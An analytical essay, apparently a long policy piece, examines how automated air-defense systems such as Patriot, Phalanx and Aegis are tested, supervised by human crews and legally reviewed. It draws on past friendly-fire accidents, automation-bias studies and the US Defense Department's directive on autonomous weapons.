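After about 20 hours of running, the Patriot's range gate had shifted so far that the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The computer scientist Robert Skeel noted a puzzle in this explanation in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. To predict a missile's movement, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by the same small fraction, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Skeel learned that when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion of clock time, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places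 that needed it. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled, and the partial improvement made the program as a whole worse.

Earlier experience with the Patriot gave little warning because its designers had expected it to fight aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours. US commanders in the Gulf also chose not to use data recorders, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use them, and the data the Patriot project office received from them on February 11 showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours.

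Army engineers released corrected software on February 16. Five days later, the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Officials could have calculated a limit from the Israeli data, since a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift, at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data this way. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

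GAO reports that the corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missiles Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24, but nobody installed it in the battery's computer until after the attack. Both accounts can be true if the software took two days to reach Dhahran after entering the country. Even a working clock might not have saved the soldiers, since there are doubts about how often Patriots hit Scuds.

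### What an update does to earlier evidence

Thirty thousand error-free tracks are evidence about the version of the software that processed them. After an update, they count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. Programmers who change one altitude limit can often identify which decisions it affects and test those. Retraining a neural network, however, can change all of its internal values, so a classifier that learns to recognize a new drone may become worse at recognizing gulls.

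Engineers can replay the old tracks through the new version and examine every decision that changed. This is quick and would catch a classifier that starts labeling airliners as missiles. It might miss the Patriot's clock error, though, because replaying short recordings might restart the clock each time. The Army later ran an endurance test to see whether long running times caused other problems.

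The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests after a system is changed, to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. These tests should use automated tools where feasible. If a change adds a new operating state, such as an additional automatic mode, testers must study how the system behaves in that state. A change in how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

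The directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram AI-based systems quickly. The two requirements conflict when the enemy changes its drones every few weeks. A developer who releases a new classifier every week would have to process about 4,300 tracks a day to repeat a 30,000-track test for each release. Recorded data makes that possible for harmless traffic, but the developer may have only a handful of recordings of a new drone.

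### Phalanx and Oerlikon accidents

On the day of the Dhahran attack, the frigate *Jarrett* was near the battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait. The crew of a British destroyer saw smoke ashore and warned of a likely missile, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metal strips that give false radar echoes. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and hit the battleship with 20 mm rounds. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* also lists one Phalanx incident in that war.

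In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* shot down a US Navy A-6E with its Phalanx during an exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing the ship's target about 5.5 to 6 km behind it, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*. At 340 knots, the aircraft was just over half a minute ahead of the target. Both crew members ejected, and the *Yuugiri* rescued them.

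An investigation blamed two officers for the accidental Japanese downing of a U.S. Navy plane. *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reported that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice. A Japanese navy official had first suggested a mechanical problem, according to *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

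Neither Phalanx seems to have broken down, so testers who counted only mechanical and software faults would have recorded no failures for either gun. The directive defines failure more broadly, to include failures caused by human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, decoys and situations nobody foresaw. A test under that definition has to include the crew, its procedures and the other ships nearby.

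On October 12, 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training center at Lohatla. The cause was not the gun firing on its crew autonomously, as many people assumed, though ITWeb reported at the time that the armed forces were checking for a software fault.

The available evidence points to a mechanical failure. Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that eight guns were firing at ground targets in manual mode, with their barrels clamped in position (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). One gun jammed, and technicians repaired it. When it resumed firing, it swung to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the line of guns in under a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) instead reports eight rounds in two seconds.

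*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a board of inquiry found a broken connection between the hand-drive selector and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of that type had sheared pins. The same kind of pin had failed in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also found a mechanical cause.

Richard Young, a defense IT expert whom Engelbrecht quotes, was sure there had been negligence and believed the crew had not fitted end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning beyond a set arc. Outsiders could not easily check this. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition politician was still calling for the government to publish the inquiry's report after Lekota had left office. The broken connection would explain why the gun moved and a missing end-stop why nothing stopped it, and neither fault involves software choosing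 a target.

### When layers fail together

Ten sheared pins among 48 guns also mean that a commander could not have treated each gun's failure as separate bad luck. Defense planners face the same problem when they rely on several layers, such as long-range missiles, short-range missiles and guns. If each of three layers misses 20% of attackers and their failures are independent, only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

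of the attackers get through all three, or fewer than one in 100.

If a quarter of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a wrong label on a common network, all three layers fail together in 5% of cases. Each layer still misses 20% of attackers when tested alone, but about 5.4% now get through all three, nearly seven times as many as if the layers failed independently. Improving one layer's interceptors would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for almost all the attackers that get through.

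Layers of defense can fail together if they share radar data, software, training examples or a power supply. Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and seaports around Dhahran, but if their computers all had the same clock error and had run long enough, they would all have lost the same Scud. Two interceptors fired at one target are not independent either if both follow the same faulty track.

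Testers can check whether two layers of defense share a weakness by looking only at the targets that get past the first layer and counting how many the second stops. If the guns stop 80% of all targets but only 30% of those that the missiles missed, the two layers share a weakness. Measuring this takes many more tests, since a good first layer leaves few targets for the second.

Extra layers can also increase the number of false engagements. If three layers judge each track separately and each wrongly fires at one harmless track in 10,000, an airliner that passes all three faces almost three times the risk it would face from one. Planners can lower that risk by requiring two independent checks to agree before any layer fires, but then an attacker can get through if either check fails.

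### US test requirements and the capacity to meet them

The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence", and how much is sufficient depends on the consequences of a mistake. The directive sets no numerical limit for false engagements, but the Pentagon's research chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Officials must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the system still does its job, and the directive states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

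Supervised systems that protect ships and bases are exempt from senior approval, but these testing rules still apply to them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine performs. An automatic battery depends heavily on indirect control, so weaker testing reduces the human control that the Pentagon claims to keep.

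The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them, approves the test plans for major programs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, calling some of its functions redundant, ordered its staff cut by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The services still have their own test organizations, so the number of tests need not fall. But a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to be lenient, and fewer people outside the services can now check whether its tests were realistic.

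Other changes have put more weight on speed. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Much of the directive is department policy, which the board can apparently waive, but a statute separately requires operational tests of major programs before full-rate production. President Trump's order in June to update the directive could also change its testing rules. Hegseth's September memorandum aims to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems that have already been tested, which makes it more important that the old tests match the new location.

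A quick approval can be reasonable if the military keeps collecting evidence afterwards. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must confirm that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. The Israeli recorders provided this kind of monitoring in 1991 and revealed a fault that earlier tests had missed. The Army then needed people to analyze the data, correct the program and tell every crew what to do in the meantime.

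### Whether beating the human crew is enough

Human crews have shot down airliners and friendly jets, so many people argue that a machine need only make fewer mistakes than the crew it replaces. If it does, keeping the crew in charge leads to more deaths. The comparison has to count missed attackers as well as false engagements, because a crew could avoid every false engagement by never firing.

Combat records include too few incidents to show whether automated systems or people shoot down friendly aircraft more often. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in a campaign of about 41,000 coalition sorties. In the main phase of the 2026 war against Iran, US forces flew nearly 36,000 sorties, and a Kuwaiti fighter pilot probably shot down three F-15Es in a single incident. If these incidents were random, the 2003 incident rate could be between one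 in 6,000 sorties and one in 170,000, and the 2026 rate between one in 6,500 and one in 1.4 million. These ranges overlap almost completely. Crews also supervised the Patriots, so the comparison is not strictly between machines and people.

A controlled comparison would give better evidence but would take a long time. Suppose a crew makes one false engagement in 1,000 tracks and the software makes one in 2,000. Testers would have to give each about 47,000 tracks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. At 200 tracks a day, the crew would need about 235 days. The testers would also have to decide which crew to use, since a rested crew with good displays may do much better than a tired one. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one military AI system do not always apply to another, and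 that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends more on the context than on the system itself. A favorable result for a gun on a ship would therefore be weak evidence about a missile network over a city.

Software with a lower average error rate than human crews could still cause a worse disaster, because every battery running it can share the same fault. Suppose 50 batteries each meet the same unusual kind of airliner on the same day. If each crew independently has a 10% chance of firing at it, about five airliners are lost on average, and the chance of losing more than 15 is tiny. If the batteries instead share software that has a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes it fire at such airliners, the average loss is also five, but there is a 10% chance of losing all 50. An enemy who discovers such a fault can also trigger it on purpose.

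Human errors are also partly linked, because crews receive the same training and warnings, and news of a deadly attack can make all of them quicker to fire. Software is easier to correct after a mistake, because engineers can fix the same fault in every battery, while officers have to retrain crews one by one. Shared faults are most dangerous when many batteries can repeat a mistake before anyone notices the first one.

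Doing better than the crew is therefore a reasonable minimum, but a commander who gives many batteries the same software also needs protection against a fault they all share. After a suspected false engagement, a network could suspend automatic fire at that class of target in every battery, although an enemy might stage such an incident to open a gap in the defense. Some batteries could use a separately written program to check each shot. The military could also install an update in a few batteries first and watch for errors, but the others would keep any fault that the update corrects. At Dhahran, the Army had released the corrected software nine days before the Scud hit, but it had not yet reached the battery.

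## What a human supervisor can do in the available seconds

Until a battery receives the fix for a software fault, the person at the console may be all that prevents it from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Her power to veto a shot, which officials who defend automatic fire often cite, helps only if she can tell that the shot is wrong before the missile arrives.

### What a veto needs

To stop a wrong shot, a supervisor needs six things:

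- Attention: she is watching the right track when the system prepares to fire.
- An understandable picture: the display shows what the system is about to do, to which object and in which mode.
- Independent information: she has evidence about the object that does not come from the software's own label.
- Time: enough seconds remain to weigh that evidence and act.
- Skill: she knows how the system tends to go wrong and what ordinary traffic looks like.
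- Power to stop the shot: the control works, and her commanders won't punish her for using it.

If each of these six conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold at once only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). In practice they tend to fail together, because a heavy attack takes up the supervisor's attention and time when the radio channels are busiest.

Independent information is the easiest to overlook. When only 1% of the traffic is hostile, the classifier described earlier flags about as many harmless tracks as hostile ones. The table uses invented error rates to show how different supervisors would judge 20 flagged tracks, ten of each kind.

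| What the supervisor has to go on | Harmless tracks engaged (of 10) | Attackers engaged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The label, which she always accepts | 10 | 10 |
| The label, but she vetoes three shots in ten out of caution | 7 | 7 |
| A separate source that exposes 80% of wrong labels and casts doubt on 5% of right ones | 2 | 9.5 |
| The same source, when half the wrong labels come from a fault that also affects it | 6 | 9.5 |

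A supervisor who sees only the label can make the battery fire less often but not more accurately. If the display also shows the object's height and speed, she may notice that they don't fit the label, which helps unless the radar itself is wrong. Knowing that friendly jets are due back also gives her independent information.

### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

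At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The defence minister told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile and fired under its self-defense rules, and he listed the failure of the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system among the causes (Caplin, 2004). FlightGlobal reported that investigators suspected a power failure and that the IFF had appeared to the crew to be working. The minister also cited the "wide classification criteria" that the Patriot used to recognize anti-radiation missiles (The Register, 2004).

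The Patriot crew had almost none of the six things. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, John Hawley writes that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley is an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot crews after the war. A British newspaper report in the AI Incident Database describes the crew as inexperienced and without direct communications. FlightGlobal says the battery was in "autonomous mode" and links this to its communications, so the phrase probably has its older meaning, that the unit was cut off from headquarters. Even the missing IFF reply misled the crew, because a real anti-radiation missile would not have replied either. News that a friendly jet was on its way home could have saved the Tornado, but the crew needed a working link to get it.

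US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. If so, the soldiers followed the rules and still killed two allies, so disciplining them would not have prevented a repeat.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This step was meant to give people a chance to check the target again before firing.

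On April 2, under this arrangement, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning from a mission in an F/A-18. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), electromagnetic interference had created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its own seeker, which detected White's jet.

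Nothing would have launched without that order, so in one sense a human was in the loop. But the tactical director did not know or did not remember what the order would do. A display that read "automatic: will fire when ready" might have helped, even if more time or a better radar would not have.

Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that the Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but he later described a false track with no object behind it. A check on the jet's identity could have exposed the first error, while to catch the second, the crew needed to ask whether any other radar had detected the missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigators blamed operators at two Patriot batteries, which suggests that a second battery was not much of a check.

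An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

The Air Force then barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. The order protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

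In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The pilot chose the target himself, so the mistake was human, though a machine's error seems to have prompted it.

### Why the crews trusted the label

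The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The military IFF system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defense units shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The batteries also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

That way of operating suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for each of the nine ballistic missiles the Patriots engaged. The board recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training, as well as safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army wanted the automation mainly for missile defense, which the board called a substantial success because the batteries stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth.

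Hawley points out that two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. An operator deciding whether to believe the next "missile" label should consider that rate rather than a pilot's risk of being hit on any one sortie, which was only about one in 20,000.

Hawley traces the causes back decades. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Airliners and friendly jets do not fly there, so it made sense to give people few chances to intervene. Patriot used the same logic at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Tests of Patriot showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it.

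After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also reduced its crews' training and experience. Control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's board of inquiry criticized "rote drills" and thought the Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". According to Hawley, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

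Hawley had warned against the automatic mode since at least 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but the Defense Science Board made similar criticisms of the training and the reliance on automation. Hawley is more pessimistic than the board and writes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the policy on human control. Major General Michael Vane, who asked him to investigate, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone knows what adequate training for it would be, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right.

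### What experiments show about automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how readily people accept a machine's advice in a task close to air defense. The experiment included 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from each one's features whether it was friendly or hostile.

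In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether it was right.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

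Some of the advice was correct, however, so switching does not necessarily show bias. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Participants also looked at a picture of the aircraft and gave their own answer before they heard the advice. A Patriot operator, by contrast, starts with the computer's conclusions, which MIT Technology Review describes as icons on a screen. Participants therefore had independent information that a crew may lack, so the experiment may understate how much a crew depends on the label.

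In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
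| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all AI trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. A good supervisor should behave this way. Training may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at recognizing the aircraft to begin with, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public survey also dates from 2022, before many people had used AI tools. And the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for course credit, which doesn't reproduce the conditions of a night shift at a missile battery.

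The study reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the other group, in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The researchers say they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, yet their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If they counted all of those rounds, the 45% includes cadets who rejected no advice because they were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

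Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their experiment could not test errors of omission, in which an operator misses an attack because the system raises no alarm. They also cite an earlier research review, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a classifier can therefore make human supervision of it less effective. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who checks 50 a day encounters a mistake about once every 20 days and gets little practice in recognizing mistakes.

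### Whether air defense has already made human control nominal

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defense has, in some situations, become "meaningless" in two senses. The speed and complexity of the system keep operators from deliberating, and "human control" has come to mean less over the decades as militaries automated more tasks. No government announced this lower standard, but Bode and Watts think military practice has made it normal, and that it undercuts United Nations talks on legally requiring meaningful human control. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and what is happening around them, and that they can question the system's choice.

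The Patriot's history supports both parts of the argument. The crew that shot down the Tornado had under ten seconds to decide. And when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, but by 2003 they were using it routinely. However, Bode and Watts base their detailed analysis on four air defense systems involved in shootdowns of civilian or friendly aircraft. Crews that stop a wrong shot rarely make the news, so these cases show that human control can be nominal but not how often it is.

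People who think the problem can be fixed reply that the Army gave its crews poor training, poor displays and too few people, and that it could change all three. Since 2003 the Army has added oversight of firing decisions, taught trainees to question the system's labels and built incidents like those of 2003 into their training. But Hawley found in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, similar errors occurred. Bode and Watts accept that good training is necessary but say it is "not a panacea". The Patriot record can't settle the dispute, because the Army has carried out only part of the remedy.

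### Patriot and Aegis crews compared

The Navy's Aegis ships offer a partial test, because they had much of what the critics wanted for Patriot. In 2003, two soldiers in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements under a battalion post. An Aegis ship has a whole control room, with the captain on board. Its crew can also set automatic fire separately for different kinds of track, while Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode".

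In a 2006 test, the Army tried to narrow the gap by giving a Patriot battalion a new fire coordination center, which Hawley compares to the control room of an Aegis cruiser. A larger team with a wider picture would make the decision to fire. During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the dropped or mismatched tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley also reports that the unit's training had gone badly, so the test is weak evidence of whether the center would work with a competent crew. A larger team also has to decide as quickly as two people in a van.

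Aegis crews have also made serious mistakes, on the *Vincennes* despite correct sensor data and on the *Gettysburg* despite having enough time to check. More people and finer settings did not compensate for the faulty IFF on the *Gettysburg*. Accident rates would not show which system has the better crews, because ships and land batteries encounter different air traffic and outsiders can't count the wrong shots that crews have prevented.

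The Aegis switch that blocks every launch resembles the standby setting that went wrong on the Patriot launchers. If a crew released the switch while a false track met the criteria for automatic fire, the ship could presumably launch at once. A safer design would require a separate command to fire after any such block is lifted, at least when there are a few seconds to give it. During a saturation attack, that extra step could let missiles through. Hawley himself accepts near-autonomous fire in such an attack, because operators who control the system too tightly could be overwhelmed.

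### Which remedies fit which failure

Each remedy addresses only some of the six needs. A display that shows the current mode and the evidence behind a label would have helped the tactical director in 2003 more than another month of drills. The Tornado crew needed a data link. Longer postings and practice on confusing cases build skill, and Hawley wants designers to try prototypes on experienced operators early enough to change the system. None of these remedies gives people more time to decide, so against the fastest attacks commanders still depend on the settings they approved beforehand.

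Measuring how often a crew misses errors planted in exercises, as suggested earlier, takes many planted errors. If the crew rejects all 30, its true miss rate is probably below 10%. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 planted errors without a miss, or almost six years at one a week. Frequent planted errors would also give operators a reason to stay alert, which is why airports show baggage inspectors images of fake weapons on their screens. The Army could hardly do this during a real attack, since a crew that suspected a trick might veto a shot at a real missile. Crews who know they are in an exercise will probably look harder than they would at the end of a quiet night, so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low.

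## Legal review and official approval

A crew will catch only some of a machine's mistakes, so much depends on the lawyers and officials who review the weapon before the crew receives it. The lawyers ask whether forces can use it within the law of war, and the officials ask whether it works well enough for a particular job.

### What the law of war asks

Only people and states can break the law of war, so it applies to the commander who switches on an automatic battery rather than to the battery itself. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The treaty counts defensive violence as an "attack", so shooting at an approaching aircraft falls under the same rules as bombing a bridge.

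Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties, which work roughly as follows:

- Distinction: forces may aim only at combatants and military objectives. If they doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as an airliner, is serving the enemy, they must presume that it is not.
- Proportionality: even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the civilian harm expected from it is excessive compared with the military advantage.
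- Precautions: forces must do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

The treaty also requires a state to review each new weapon before adopting it, to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. A lawyer can review a rifle without knowing how well soldiers will identify their targets, but an autonomous weapon does part of the identifying, so the reviewer needs to know how often it misidentifies aircraft and in what kind of air traffic.

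None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot. But no sensor can measure proportionality, so someone has to judge it, and with an automatic battery they have to do so when choosing the settings.

### A missile over open sea

The easiest case is a missile flying at a warship far from land, because the missile carries nobody and has no civilian use. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls missiles "military objectives by nature". It considers autonomous fire at such objects much less risky than fire at things that are military only because of how someone is using them. A bus that carried soldiers this morning, for example, may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

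Proportionality hardly matters if no civilians are nearby. The commander still has to take precautions against misidentifying the target and against hitting whatever lies behind it, since rounds that miss keep flying. In 1991, the USS *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun hit a friendly battleship while firing at a cloud of chaff.

### An aircraft with people aboard

An enemy fighter is a lawful target even though firing at it will probably kill the pilot, but a pilot who has ejected from an aircraft in distress may not be attacked while parachuting down. The legal difficulty with crewed aircraft is mostly doubt about whether a particular aircraft is a lawful target, and the law doesn't say how sure a commander must be. A reasonable mistake is not automatically a violation, but skipping a feasible check can be.

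This makes some automatic settings hard to defend. Suppose a battery fires at every aircraft that sends no friendly reply to its identification query. Airliners never send that reply, so a commander who relies on its absence when airliners are nearby has done little to verify the target. Comparing tracks with civilian transponder broadcasts takes little effort and is therefore usually feasible, so a commander would need a good reason to omit that check.

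### An interception over a city

Wreckage keeps moving after a hit. Ignoring air resistance, a piece that breaks off in level flight lands ahead of the interception point by

distance = speed × √(2 × height ÷ gravity).

Heavy wreckage from a cruise missile hit at 250 m/s and 300 m up would travel almost 2 km forward before landing. Suppose the missile's route to an airfield crosses a town 4 km wide, and the airfield is 10 km past the town's far edge. A hit anywhere from 2 km before the town to the middle of it would drop wreckage on the town. The commander can forbid automatic fire along that stretch, which the missile crosses in 16 seconds. The missile then has 12 km left to fly, which takes 48 seconds, so the battery can still shoot. The forbidden stretch should be longer in practice, because wreckage scatters and pieces of the interceptor fall too. Even so, waiting is a feasible precaution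 here, and software can apply it more exactly than a person could.

If the airfield lies just behind the town, the battery has to fire over the houses or let the missile through. Suppose intercepting it carries a 10% chance that the warhead survives and kills 20 residents, or two expected deaths, and letting it through would destroy two parked jets. The law gives no formula for weighing the deaths against the jets. A commander has to decide in advance whether to accept that risk to protect the jets, and may decide differently for a raid of thirty missiles.

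Firing is easier to justify when the missile is aimed at a hospital, because holding fire would probably kill more people. But the treaty requires weighing civilian harm against *military* advantage, and it is debatable whether saving one's own civilians counts as a military advantage. There is also some doubt about how far the rules on attacks protect a state's own population from its own interceptors. Separately, the treaty requires states to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations and, where they can, to avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas, so choosing a battery's site is a legal question as well as a tactical one.

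### The approval path

For US weapons, legal review is one step in the process set by the Department of Defense's 2023 directive. The service that wants the weapon first determines whether it needs senior approval. If the service finds that the weapon does not, it should document that finding before formal development and again before fielding. A working group with members from policy, research, acquisition, testing, the legal office and the Joint Staff can advise on unclear cases.

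If the weapon does need senior approval, the service sends its request to the Pentagon's policy chief. Before formal development, three people must approve: the policy chief, the research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment,
- the system can keep its engagements within the intended time and area,
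- the way it selects targets takes account of risks to things that are not targets,
- there are plans for realistic tests, and
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

For the review before fielding, the acquisition chief replaces the research chief, and the reviewers require evidence instead of the plans they accepted earlier. They must verify that trained people have shown they can use the system with appropriate judgment, that the tests covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The legal review must also be complete by this point.

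The approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside that approval, the weapon needs both approvals again. An autonomous battery approved to shoot down missiles at sea would probably need them again before it could be fielded against aircraft over land.

When military need is urgent, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate requirements for testing and legal review, so those appear to stay in force. Lawyers may have little time, however. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reports that Pentagon guidance sets a general target of 10 days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, starting when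 the lawyers have the information they need.

### Which air defense systems skip senior review

Much of air defense does not need approval from those three officials. The main exemption covers an autonomous system that has a supervising operator able to intervene, selects "materiel targets" (equipment, not people), and provides local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. The system must also protect a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard. The weapon can be located elsewhere and defend them over a network.

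The directive names no systems, so the answers in this table are inferences from its wording.

| System and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship, with a sailor at the console | No | Supervised local defense of a crewed ship |
| Aegis firing automatically at missiles heading for another ship in its group | Probably not | The exemption includes networked defense |
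| Patriot in automatic mode at a staffed air base | No | Supervised defense of an installation |
| The same battery with no operator able to intervene | Yes | Nobody supervises it |
| Automatic guns at a depot with no staff | Yes | No people to protect |
| Automatic missiles protecting a whole city | Unclear | A city is not plainly an "installation" |
| Golden Dome boost-phase interceptors that fire automatically | Probably | Defending a continent from orbit is not local |
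| Jammer that automatically disables drones | No | A separate exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Missile battery with no automatic mode | No | Semi-autonomous |

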